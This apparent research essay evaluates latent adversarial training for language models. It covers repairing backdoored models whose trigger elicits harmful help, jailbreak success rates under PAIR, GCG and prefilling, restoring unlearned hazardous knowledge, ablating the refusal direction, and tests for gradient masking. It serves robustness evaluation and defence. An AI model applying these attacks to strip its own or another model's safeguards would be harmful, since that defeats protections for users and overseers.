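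LAT's advantage against unfamiliar attacks on images came from tests with 18 kinds of attack. Such attacks usually follow the classifier's gradients, so masking could have weakened them too. LAT had almost no advantage on the text classifier, which was tested with adversarial examples written by people, and masking cannot affect those. LAT's large gains over adversarial training were therefore on images, and of these gains, only the one on patches came from a test that masking cannot distort.

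Sheshadri and colleagues got much better results with a targeted attack. They tried to repair five backdoored models, in each of which a keyword made the model helpful with harmful requests. They used a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, with or without LAT. The LAT attack perturbed four layers at the prompt's positions to make the model prefer the harmful response. They tested each model with its real trigger, which they had not used in the repair, and a separate reward model scored the responses for harmlessness.

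As described earlier, LAT raised one model's score with the trigger from −12.9 to 2.7. The table gives average scores for three of the other models.

| Model | With trigger, before repair | With trigger, ordinary fine-tuning | With trigger, fine-tuning with LAT | No trigger, fine-tuning with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| B | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| C | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

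On the remaining model, ordinary fine-tuning made the backdoor slightly stronger. When the researchers trained that model using a red team's rough guesses at the trigger, it scored −12.7 without LAT and 2.4 with it.

Masking cannot explain these large improvements, because no search took place. But the backdoors are not completely gone. The trigger still changes Model B's behaviour considerably, with a score of 3.9 without it and 0.0 with it.

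Sheshadri and colleagues may have succeeded where earlier results were mixed because of the target they chose. They optimized their attack to elicit harmful answers, which the backdoors also produced. Casper and colleagues used an untargeted attack, which was not especially likely to elicit the planted nonsense strings. If this explains the difference, LAT works best against failures whose general kind the developer can name in advance.

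A trigger test also can't show what LAT changed inside the model. A backdoor needs a mechanism that detects the trigger and one that produces the bad behaviour. Training could break the detector but leave the second mechanism intact. The trigger would then fail, but a strong enough latent attack might still produce the behaviour. The trigger may also move the activations by more than ε, so resistance to it is weak evidence of robustness to perturbations inside the ε-ball.

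### Attacks on text

For their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with refusal training and embedding-space adversarial training. They tested the result against six kinds of prompt attack. PAIR and prefilling, which supplies the opening words of the answer, don't use gradients. AutoPrompt and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) use gradients at the embeddings to choose which tokens to change. The researchers also combined GCG with the many-shot attack, which puts a long series of example conversations before the request. The table gives success rates on Llama 3 8B.

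| Attack | Follows gradients | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | No | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | No | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | No | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | Yes | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | Yes | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | Yes | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

If LAT had worked mainly by masking gradients, the success rates of gradient-based attacks should have fallen by a much larger proportion than those of other attacks. Relative to refusal training, the rates for PAIR and GCG both fell by about 77%, which suggests that masking was not the main cause. The comparison is rough because most of the rates are close to zero, so judging a few responses differently would change the proportions. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. A different automatic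 judge put PAIR's success rate on the original Llama 3 model at 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the ranking of the defences stayed similar.

The last column adds two kinds of adversarial training at once, so the table doesn't show how much LAT contributed on Llama 3. The researchers also found jailbreaks for the final model by hand, though with some difficulty.

PAIR and prefilling test only activations that text can produce. A model could resist both attacks even if PGD missed many harmful perturbations inside the ε-ball. The jailbreak results are good evidence that LAT makes models safer to chat with, which was its purpose, but weak evidence that the models are robust to hidden-layer perturbations.

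### Knowledge that comes back

Developers also use LAT for unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, then tried to restore the knowledge by training each model on the same two examples for up to 20 iterations. They reported how much of the lost score came back:

gap closed = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

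Relearning from two examples closed an average of 59.9% of the gap for models unlearned with LAT and 74.7% for those unlearned without it, so LAT made the knowledge harder to restore. But two examples cannot teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there in both cases.

Even that advantage arises partly because the measure is the share of the lost score that relearning restores. Gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains the model to give hazardous text a low probability, lowered the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4%. Relearning raised it to 63.0%, closing slightly more than the whole gap. With LAT added, the score fell to 26.9% and relearning raised it to 55.4%, closing 80% of the gap. The LAT model therefore regained more percentage points (28.5 compared with 25.6) but a smaller share of its loss, because its score had fallen further.

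Relearning fine-tunes the model's weights rather than searching for a perturbation, so a failure of PGD at the hidden layers can't directly distort the result. But fine-tuning also passes gradients back through the same layers, so a flat region or a saturated output could slow it too.

Che, Casper and colleagues got a less favourable result in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B under 11 attacks, some on prompts and some on the model's activations or weights. One method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. The strongest attack on activations or weights raised the biology score from 26% to 57% for the model with RMU alone, and from 32% to 64% for the model with RMU and LAT. The original model scored 70%, so the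 attack recovered about 70% of the lost score without LAT and 84% with it. The comparison uses one checkpoint per method, so the difference may not be reliable, but it shows no benefit from adding LAT.

RMU is a clear case of masked gradients in a language model. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that RMU models strongly resist GCG because the attacker receives "unreliable, uninformative gradient signals". The paper presents this as robustness. However, the best prompt attack that Che and colleagues tried raised the RMU model's score to only 34%, while their best attack on its internals raised it to 57%, so the model still held knowledge that a different method could recover. When LAT is combined with RMU, a gradient attack may therefore fail because of RMU's masking, even if LAT adds none.

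### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, attacked a LAT model's activations with a method that doesn't follow gradients. Earlier work had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. To estimate this direction, they took the average activation on 100 harmful requests at layer 14 and subtracted the average on 100 harmless ones. They then removed the direction from every activation x:

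x′ = x − r(r·x)

Here r is the direction, scaled to length 1. They did this at all layers and token positions, then counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

They compared Llama 2 7B Chat with two fine-tuned versions of it, one with embedding-space adversarial training and one with LAT. The LAT version was trained with an untargeted attack at layer 4, using Casper's published code. They also tried directions computed from one model on another. The table gives refusal rates, so higher numbers mean a more robust model.

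| Model attacked | Its own direction | Direction from the original model | Direction from the LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more robust to directions taken from other models but more vulnerable to its own. LAT comes last in the first column, but its 95% confidence interval (13.7% to 20.1%) overlaps the original model's (16.9% to 23.9%), so the difference may be due to chance.

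The first column also compares attacks of different strength. The model with embedding-space adversarial training looks by far the most robust there, with a refusal rate of 38.1%, but its own direction was a poor attack, and the LAT model's direction lowers the rate to 13.7%. Under the strongest direction tried on each model, the refusal rates are 10.8% for the original, 13.7% for embedding-space adversarial training and 16.9% for LAT. LAT then has the highest rate, and its interval no longer overlaps the original model's, though it does overlap that of embedding-space adversarial training.

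This matters for transfer tests, which apply an attack computed on one model to another. An evaluator who used only the original model's direction would report that the LAT model refuses 25.8% of the time, and would miss the stronger attack computed from the LAT model's own activations. An evaluator who used only each model's own direction would greatly overrate embedding-space adversarial training. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence of robustness, though a successful one shows vulnerability as well as any other successful attack does. It is safest to try directions from several models, including the one under test, and report the worst result for each model tested.

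The LAT model's refusal direction was the strongest on every model, perhaps because LAT had concentrated refusal in fewer directions. Abbas and colleagues found that the top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the model with embedding-space adversarial training. On this measure, LAT made refusal easier to locate, the opposite of encrypting it. But the objection under Jermyn's post was about harmful behaviour, and a model could have both an easily located refusal direction and well-hidden harmful circuits.

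Removing a direction also differs from the attack LAT trains against, because it has no bound ε on perturbation size, changes every layer, and doesn't search over perturbations. The experiment covers only one small model and an untargeted form of LAT, so it doesn't show how Sheshadri and colleagues' models would respond.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have attacked a LAT model's hidden layers with a stronger attack than the one used in training while keeping to the same perturbation bound. This kind of experiment was decisive for image classifiers, where multi-step attacks within the training bound exposed the failures of one-step adversarial training.

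Che and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their 11 attacks include latent perturbations like those of Sheshadri and colleagues, and they tried to jailbreak at least one model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT. But every attack was universal, meaning that one perturbation had to work on all prompts. Under the same size limit, the best universal perturbation can't be more effective on any one prompt than the best perturbation for that prompt alone, and LAT normally trains against perturbations chosen for each prompt. A failed universal attack would therefore be weak evidence about masking.

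*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests a model with both circuit breakers and LAT. Its latent attack perturbs five layers for 64 steps, more than LAT usually uses in training. The attack is also universal and shrinks its step size by 5% at a time. If it does this after every step, the 64 steps add up to only about 19 full-sized ones. The perturbation has no size limit, so a successful attack might have required one far outside the training ball. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the defended model resisted this attack better than a model that had never seen most of the relevant text. It did worse when it had to answer without seeing the options.

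The same model's resistance disappeared quickly when the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary encyclopaedia text with no instruction in hazardous biology, so the defence had left the knowledge in the weights. This makes it seem more likely that the unbounded latent attack failed because its search was weak than because there was nothing to find. It doesn't prove that a small change to the activations could have reached the knowledge, because fine-tuning changes the network itself.

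*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) measures robustness at the hidden layers. It trains models on perturbations at their most fragile layers and reports an improvement on held-out requests. Because the test uses the same kind of perturbation as the training, it shows that the defence generalizes to new requests but not whether it withstands a stronger attack.

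Newer work hasn't filled the gap. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, from September 2026, trains three applications with LAT to stop models leaking private information. The attacks it describes for testing them are prompts, not latent attacks.

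## Tests that detect a defeated optimizer

After a latent attack fails, an evaluator can test the attack before drawing conclusions about the model. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack relied on misleading gradients, and cautioned that the list may be incomplete. They wrote it for attacks on image models, so the versions for activations rest on reasoning about how the attacks work, not on experiments.

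The ReLU gate from earlier is a good case for trying these tests because we know that a harmful state lies 3.5 away from the starting activation and that PGD with ε = 5 never finds it.

### Five warning signs

**A one-step attack beats a multi-step one.** On activations, a one-step attack jumps the full distance ε along the gradient. PGD can make the same jump and then improve on it, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it may be stuck in a local minimum, its steps may be too short to cover the distance ε, or the code may be faulty. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that PGD in the four most popular attack libraries returned the last point on its path even when an earlier point had succeeded.

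Comparing a one-step attack with PGD does not detect the gate, because the gradient there is zero and both attacks stay at their starting point and perform equally. It also does not detect catastrophic overfitting, in which the gradient is a poor guide for the one-step attack and PGD performs much better.

**A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker also has the weights and gradients and so should never do worse. A black-box attack on activations still adds vectors to a hidden layer, but it chooses them based on the output scores or takes them from a closely related model.

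Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found signs of gradient masking in handwritten-digit classifiers trained with clipped and noisy gradients, a method that protects the privacy of the training data. Against two of these classifiers, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. They then tried the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients and instead starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the original. On one of the two classifiers, it succeeded on 98.3% of images within an L2 distance of 1, compared with 19.1% on an ordinary classifier. PGD's bound was in the L∞ norm, so the two attacks' rates are not directly comparable, but the classifiers that had seemed to resist PGD were the most vulnerable to the Boundary Attack.

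Finding that a white-box attack beats a black-box attack is only mildly reassuring, because black-box attacks are often weak. An attacker who can see only the outputs needs a great many queries to learn which of a perturbation's many components matter. On the gate, a black-box search that starts from the clean activation gets the same score in every direction, so it fails just as PGD does.

**An unbounded attack succeeds less than 100% of the time.** An unbounded attack on an image classifier should always succeed, so Schwinn and Geisler distrusted the low success rate against circuit breakers. For attacks on activations, whether success is guaranteed depends on where the attacker intervenes.

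It is firmest just before the output. Let h be the vector from which the model computes its scores for the next token. Let h′ be the vector at the same place in some other context, where the model's top choice is the token t. The perturbation

δ = h′ − h

turns the first vector into the second, so the model must choose t whatever the prompt was. An attacker who does this at every position of the answer can force any text made of tokens that the model would choose in some context. A solution therefore exists by construction, and an unbounded attack that misses it has a search problem. The evaluator should check only whether the model produced the target text, since forcing words out of the last layer shows nothing about what the model knows.

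An unlimited perturbation before the first layer can turn the prompt into any other prompt of the same length, so the attack is certain to succeed if one of those prompts elicits the target. The guarantee is weaker when the attack perturbs only the prompt's positions at a middle layer, because the model's answer also depends on activations in lower layers, which the attack doesn't change.

The unbounded test shows that the gate is defeating PGD. With the ReLU gate, PGD still gets a zero gradient and never moves, although the search now includes harmful states at every distance beyond 3.5. With a SiLU gate, PGD moves away from the gate, and the score rises towards −5 but never becomes positive. Pintor and colleagues recommend this test for attacks stuck in flat regions. They also check whether the gradient is exactly zero, which detects the ReLU gate but not the SiLU one.

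The evaluator has to start the unbounded attack where the bounded one started. A random starting perturbation of length 500 has a component along u with a standard deviation of about 7.8, so it opens the gate about 35% of the time. If the evaluator enlarges the random starts along with the bound, the unbounded attack will soon succeed, even though the bounded attack still gets no useful gradient.

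Passing the unbounded-attack test is weak evidence that a model's gradients are not masked. Boenisch and colleagues trained three classifiers with settings chosen to mask their gradients, and an unbounded attack still succeeded on every image, though some of the resulting images were entirely black. Ensemble Everything Everywhere also failed against an unbounded attack while blocking bounded ones.

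**Random sampling can find attacks that gradient-based search misses.** Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points in the ε-ball around an input. To apply this test to activations, the evaluator adds random vectors of length ε and checks whether any produces the bad behaviour on a prompt where PGD failed to produce it.

Both searches find nothing on the gate, but their agreement is misleading. Random sampling can find a harmful region only if it fills a noticeable share of the ball, and a region that depends on one direction among thousands is too small for that.

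The test can also raise false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would produce about 100 false successes in 100,000 draws. Some models also answer some harmful requests without any perturbation. A fair comparison gives both searches the same number of judged responses and rechecks apparent successes.

**A larger ε does not raise the success rate.** A larger ε-ball contains every smaller one, so a working attack should succeed more often as ε grows. On the gate, PGD's success rate is zero at every ε.

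A robust model also gives a flat line at zero until ε reaches its nearest harmful state, so the evaluator needs to know an ε at which the attack should succeed. For an attack just before the output, a solution is guaranteed to exist at ε = ‖h′ − h‖, the distance from the original state h to a known harmful state h′. For example, if both vectors have length 320 and are 60 degrees apart, this distance is also 320. If the attack still fails at ε = 320 after the evaluator has increased the step size in proportion to ε, the optimizer is at fault.

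### Curves and pictures of the loss

The warning signs are easier to interpret when plotted as curves. Success plotted against ε should climb to 100% if a solution must exist at a large enough ε. Success plotted against the number of steps is harder to interpret, because it levels off whether the attack has reached the worst case or got stuck. If it is still rising at the end, the attack needed more steps. Pintor and colleagues test for this by flagging any attack whose last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in its best loss.

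Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss of image classifiers along the direction of the gradient. The loss rose quickly and stayed high on an undefended classifier, and rose much less on a robust one. On classifiers with masked gradients, it rose sharply near the original image and then fell just as quickly, so an attack that followed the gradient all the way to the bound ended at a harmless input.

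Two-dimensional plots can reveal a rough surface, like the spikes that Zhang and colleagues found in Ensemble Everything Everywhere. A smooth plot is weaker evidence because the slice may miss the relevant direction. In the gate example, a slice along two random directions is perfectly flat, just as it would be if no harmful state existed. The cliff appears only if one axis points along u. Zhang and colleagues pointed one axis at an adversarial example they already had, but an evaluator whose attacks have all failed has no such example. For plots in activation space, a reasonable substitute is the difference between the model's activations on a prompt it refuses and on one it answers.

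### Measuring masking with numbers

Gomes also looked for a measure of how badly a network masks its gradients. In tests on 25 image classifiers, the two that worked best were the average cosine between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find, and the average cosine between PGD's perturbations at successive steps. Both are close to 1 if the first gradient already points the right way.

The table gives some of his results on CIFAR-10. The bound is 8/255 unless a column heading gives another value. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, and AutoAttack is the closest available estimate of true robustness. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published defences.

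| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unbounded | SPSA | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| PGD training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| FGSM training, after collapse | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Clipped training gradients | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
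| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |

PGD substantially overstated the robustness of the last three networks, where AutoAttack found many more errors. The four warning signs did not reveal this consistently. FGSM never beat PGD, and SPSA beat it on the two published defences by only half a point, which is too little to be meaningful. The unbounded attack fell short of 100% success only on Adversarial Interpolation. Doubling the bound gave the clearest sign, because it lowered accuracy by only 6 points on Feature Scatter and 3.5 on Adversarial Interpolation, compared with 21.5 on the PGD-trained network. The network with clipped training gradients showed none of the four signs.

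The cosine is low for all three networks, but even lower for the ordinary one, which PGD defeats completely. A low cosine is therefore suspicious only when the attack has failed. Gomes adds that the values vary with architecture, so each architecture needs a robust network as a reference. These results come from a rough, single-author preprint that still contains drafting notes, and the differences between defences matter more than the exact figures.

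An evaluator can compute both cosines for a latent attack without changing the formulas. Calibrating them is harder because no language model has an established record of resisting latent attacks, so there is no obvious reference. The cosines are undefined on the ReLU gate because the gradient is zero and neither attack moves.

### A defence that passes the checks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) collected the most common mistakes in defence evaluations into a checklist. Pintor and colleagues point out that evaluations of 13 defences published after it still overstated their robustness. Researchers now often run a few of the checks on their own defences, but passing them can leave much about a defence's robustness uncertain, as a recent example shows.

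In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a small module that scales down some of an image classifier's activations. To rule out masked gradients, they checked that accuracy fell with more PGD steps and with a larger bound, and that the white-box attacks in AutoAttack beat the black-box one. The defence passed all three checks, which did not include random sampling or an unbounded attack.

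| Attack on ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Without the module | With the module | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.5% | 57.0% | 9.5 points |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 30 steps | 48.2% | 52.3% | 4.1 points |
| AutoAttack | 44.3% | 47.3% | 3.0 points |

About two thirds of the gain under PGD disappears under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues report the AutoAttack figures themselves, and nothing in their results shows that the remaining three-point gain is false. But PGD overstated the defended network's accuracy by almost ten points, and the three checks did not reveal this. The researchers also took a steady gap between the PGD curves with and without the module as further evidence against masking. Both curves come from the same attack, however, so a weakness in PGD against this module could also produce the gap.

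Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different loss, gave a better hint that PGD was failing to optimize against the defense. On the network with the defense module, 30 steps of it did more damage than 100 steps of PGD. Without the module, PGD was slightly stronger.

A failed check shows that the attack has missed something. Passing such checks is necessary but not sufficient, because each check rules out only the failures it can detect.

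### Planted vulnerabilities

All the tests so far look for symptoms. The unit test that exposed the weak evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere is more direct, because it measures how often an attack finds adversarial examples that are known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, carried it out as follows:

1. Keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last.
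2. Draw 999 random points inside the ε-ball around a test picture, and one more point at a corner of the ball.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the picture and the 999 points in one class and the corner point in another. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Run the original attack on the altered classifier and record whether it finds a point in the other class.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the procedure on 512 pictures and required a success rate of 95%. They also rescaled the new layer so that its scores had the same range as the old layer's, because very large or small scores can by themselves make an attack fail.

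Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which had turned out to be weaker than claimed. The original attacks failed the test on 11. For one defence, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a bug let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. On the real defence, the attack cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

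Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack but aimed it away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the mistake on pictures that the classifier had already got wrong. The test could not expose this flaw because the altered classifier makes no mistakes on clean pictures. The other was the Feature Scatter evaluation, where the planted examples were so easy to find that random sampling found them more than 75% of the time.

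The evaluator can make the test harder by adding points to the first class or moving the dividing line closer to the corner point, either of which gives the attacker a smaller target. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random sampling. Because the evaluator eases the test until the attack passes, passing means little by itself, and the attack should be judged by how much more often it succeeds than random sampling.

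An attack that fails the test can still break the defence. Four of the improved attacks did so, though they missed some planted examples. A failed test shows that the evaluation is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the defence works.

### What a failed attack is worth

The planted test gives an estimate of attack power, the share of known vulnerabilities that the attack finds. Call it p. If a model has no harmful perturbation in the ball, the attack always fails. If it has one, the attack fails with probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule then gives

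odds of robustness after a failure = odds before × 1/(1 − p)

The 60% that Zhang and colleagues measured for Ensemble Everything Everywhere is a power in this sense, so if that attack fails, the odds of robustness are multiplied by 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the evaluator first thought the model was as likely to be vulnerable as not, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2.5:1, and the probability of a vulnerability falls from 50% to 1/3.5, or about 29%. With a power of 99%, a failed attack would multiply the odds by 100 and reduce that probability to about 1%.

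The starting estimate matters too, and the record of image defences justifies a pessimistic one.

| Attack power | Chance of a vulnerability after a failure, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

The calculation applies to one prompt at a time. Over many prompts, dividing the attack's success rate by its power gives a rough estimate of the fraction that are vulnerable. If an attack with a power of 60% succeeds on 30% of prompts, about half of them probably have a harmful perturbation in the ball.

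An evaluator cannot raise the power just by repeating the attack. A second failure would multiply the odds by another 2.5 only if the second run had an independent 60% chance of finding what the first missed. PGD from zero has no such chance on the gate, because it fails in the same way every time.

Establishing high power also requires many planted cases. If an attack finds 20 out of 20, its true power could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. To support a claim of 99% power, it would have to find about 300 in a row.

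The arithmetic assumes that natural vulnerabilities are as easy to find as planted ones. If the planted ones are harder to find, the evaluator underestimates the attack's power, which is the safer mistake. If they are easier, a failed attack looks like stronger evidence of robustness than it is. For example, the evaluator might plant a flaw that responds smoothly to changes in the activations, in a model that also contains the closed gate. PGD might find the flaw every time and never find the gate, so the evaluator would measure a power of 100% and learn nothing about the gate.

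Latent adversarial training makes this mistake more likely. Training against PGD removes the vulnerabilities that PGD finds, so those that remain are mostly ones it tends to miss. Flaws planted after training have not been selected in this way. If the attack finds 99% of planted flaws but only 20% of those that survived training, a failed attack multiplies the odds that the model has no vulnerability by 1.25, not 100. If the chance of a vulnerability was 50% before the attack, it falls to 44%, not 1%.

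### A proposal for hidden layers

A backdoored language model with a known trigger could provide planted vulnerabilities at a hidden layer. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established test:

1. Take a prompt with the trigger, and a clean copy with harmless filler of the same number of tokens in the trigger's place, so that the token positions line up.
2. Record the activations of both prompts at the chosen layer, and let δ* be the triggered activations minus the clean ones.
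3. Add δ* to the activations of the clean prompt and let the model write a full response. Keep the prompt only if the backdoor behaviour appears.
4. Set ε slightly above the length of δ*, and run the latent attack on the clean prompt without using the trigger.
5. Count how often the attack produces the backdoor behaviour.

The third step is necessary because the answer also depends on the layers below the cut, where the clean prompt's activations remain. If the behaviour appears anyway, the evaluator knows that the ball contains at least one bad perturbation, δ*.

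The test needs two controls: random sampling with the same number of runs, as in the test for images, and the same attack on a copy of the model without the backdoor. If the attack produces the behaviour just as often in the copy, the ball contains easier ways to produce it than the backdoor, and the test does not measure whether the attack can find the backdoor. This comparison is cleaner with a distinctive behaviour, such as a particular nonsense string, than with general harmfulness.

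The best way to test an attack on a model with latent adversarial training would be to plant a backdoor before that training and keep only the prompts on which the trigger still works afterwards. These vulnerabilities survived the attack used in training, so they resemble the natural ones that might remain. Model B, one of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues repaired, is a possible candidate because its trigger still had a considerable effect after the repair.

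If no trigger survives, the evaluator can plant one afterwards by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights and might undo any masking, so the evaluator should check that the attack's loss curves and cosines on ordinary harmful requests stay about the same.

The trigger's perturbation δ* can be much longer than the bound the evaluator wants to test, and an attack's power in a large ball may not carry over to a small one. The evaluator can shrink δ* step by step until the behaviour stops, to find the shortest perturbation in that direction that still works. If that is still longer than the bound, the evaluator cannot use this backdoor to measure the attack's power within the bound, and needs one whose trigger moves the activations less.

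## Stronger attacks and what each would settle

If a latent attack looks unreliable, the evaluator can try a stronger one that addresses the suspected cause of the failure. PGD may have taken poor steps, followed a useless gradient or started in the wrong part of the ball.

A successful attack disproves the original claim of robustness at a stated layer and bound only if the perturbation acts at that layer, stays within the bound and works on the unmodified model.

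| Stronger attack | Explanation it tests | Does success disprove the stated claim? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better search along the same gradients | Poor steps, too few steps or a saturated loss | Yes | Hundreds or thousands of gradient steps per prompt |
| Repaired gradients | A component with a zero, false or random gradient | Yes, once tested on the unmodified model | Finding the component |
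| Search without gradients | Slopes that mislead over short distances | Yes | A great many forward passes |
| Transferred perturbations | A bad starting point | Yes | Little, given an earlier model or a known bad prompt |
| Other layers and features | A vulnerability elsewhere, or a loss that hides one | Only if the perturbation stays at the stated layer | One more attack per layer |
| Fine-tuning | A capability that remains in the weights | No | A few training steps |

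### Better search along the same gradients

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD on image classifiers to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the run. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the ball of allowed perturbations, and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the run. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. This schedule lets the attack explore the ball early on and then refine the best point it has found.

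PGD with fixed steps tended to level off at a poor loss whatever the step size, so a long run was not necessarily a strong attack. Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 defended classifiers when both used cross-entropy. Most of the exceptions were defences that masked their gradients, and fixed steps of 2ε worked best against those.

The new loss compares scores directly. Let z_y be the score of the correct class, and let z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ be the highest and third-highest scores. The attack maximizes

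−(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all classes i other than y

Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so an overconfident classifier cannot saturate it. The choice of loss can determine the result. A defence by Pang and colleagues had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under a targeted version of the new loss.

An evaluator could adapt the idea to a target text of many tokens. At position k, let the margin mₖ be the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, given the earlier target tokens. A model that always writes its highest-scoring token will reproduce the whole text if every margin is positive, so the attack can maximize the smallest margin. The average loss per token can be low even when the model almost never begins the harmful answer, but the smallest margin cannot be high in that case. The adaptation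 follows from how such a model writes, and it would need testing on real latent attacks.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack package combines Auto-PGD, run with each of the two losses, with FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Of 49 defended classifiers without randomness, all but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight.

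The variety helps because each attack does worse than others on some classifiers. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points worse than the best attack on the same classifier, and Square Attack was once 70 points worse. The attack using the targeted version of the new loss was never more than 12 points worse.

An attack of this kind can come close to finding a classifier's true robust accuracy. One MNIST classifier has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the attack missed adversarial examples on at most 0.64% of the pictures. Most classifiers have no such proof, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack only as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench, a leaderboard with more than 120 defended models, lists the best known robust accuracy next to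 the AutoAttack figure.

The computation is moderate, at up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further evaluations for a picture that survives to the end. The gradient steps would not help with the closed ReLU gate from earlier, though, because the gradient there is zero and a better schedule only rescales it.

### Repaired gradients

The false slope of 0.01 described earlier gets PGD past a single closed gate, but it can fail when there are many. Suppose 1,000 closed gates feed the harm score, each with a weight of +10 or −10, a threshold of 3 and a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. Each false slope adds a piece of length 0.1 to the gradient, and together the pieces have a length of about 3.2. The gradient's cosine with any one gate's direction is therefore only about 0.03 in size. An attack with ε = 5 moves about 0.16 along each direction, which is too little to reach the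 threshold, so every gate stays closed.

The attacker can avoid this by giving a false slope to one gate at a time. That takes 1,000 runs in this example, and a real layer has thousands of gates. Starting with the gates that open on prompts known to produce the bad behaviour would take fewer runs. If the behaviour needs several gates to open together, even a complete set of single-gate runs could miss it.

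Against randomized classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at the same point before each step, which multiplies the computation by about 20. One such classifier, by Yang and colleagues, had a reported accuracy of 40.8%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.2%.

Most language models compute their activations without randomness and use it only to pick a word from the final scores. That random choice adds no noise to the gradient of a loss on a fixed target text. Averaging gradients over random draws is therefore useful mainly against defences that add noise to the prompt or the activations. When testing such a defence, the evaluator should try a successful perturbation on fresh noise, since it may have worked only on the draws used to find it.

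If an attack with repaired gradients fails, the evaluator may have repaired the wrong component or used a poor substitute.

### Search without gradients

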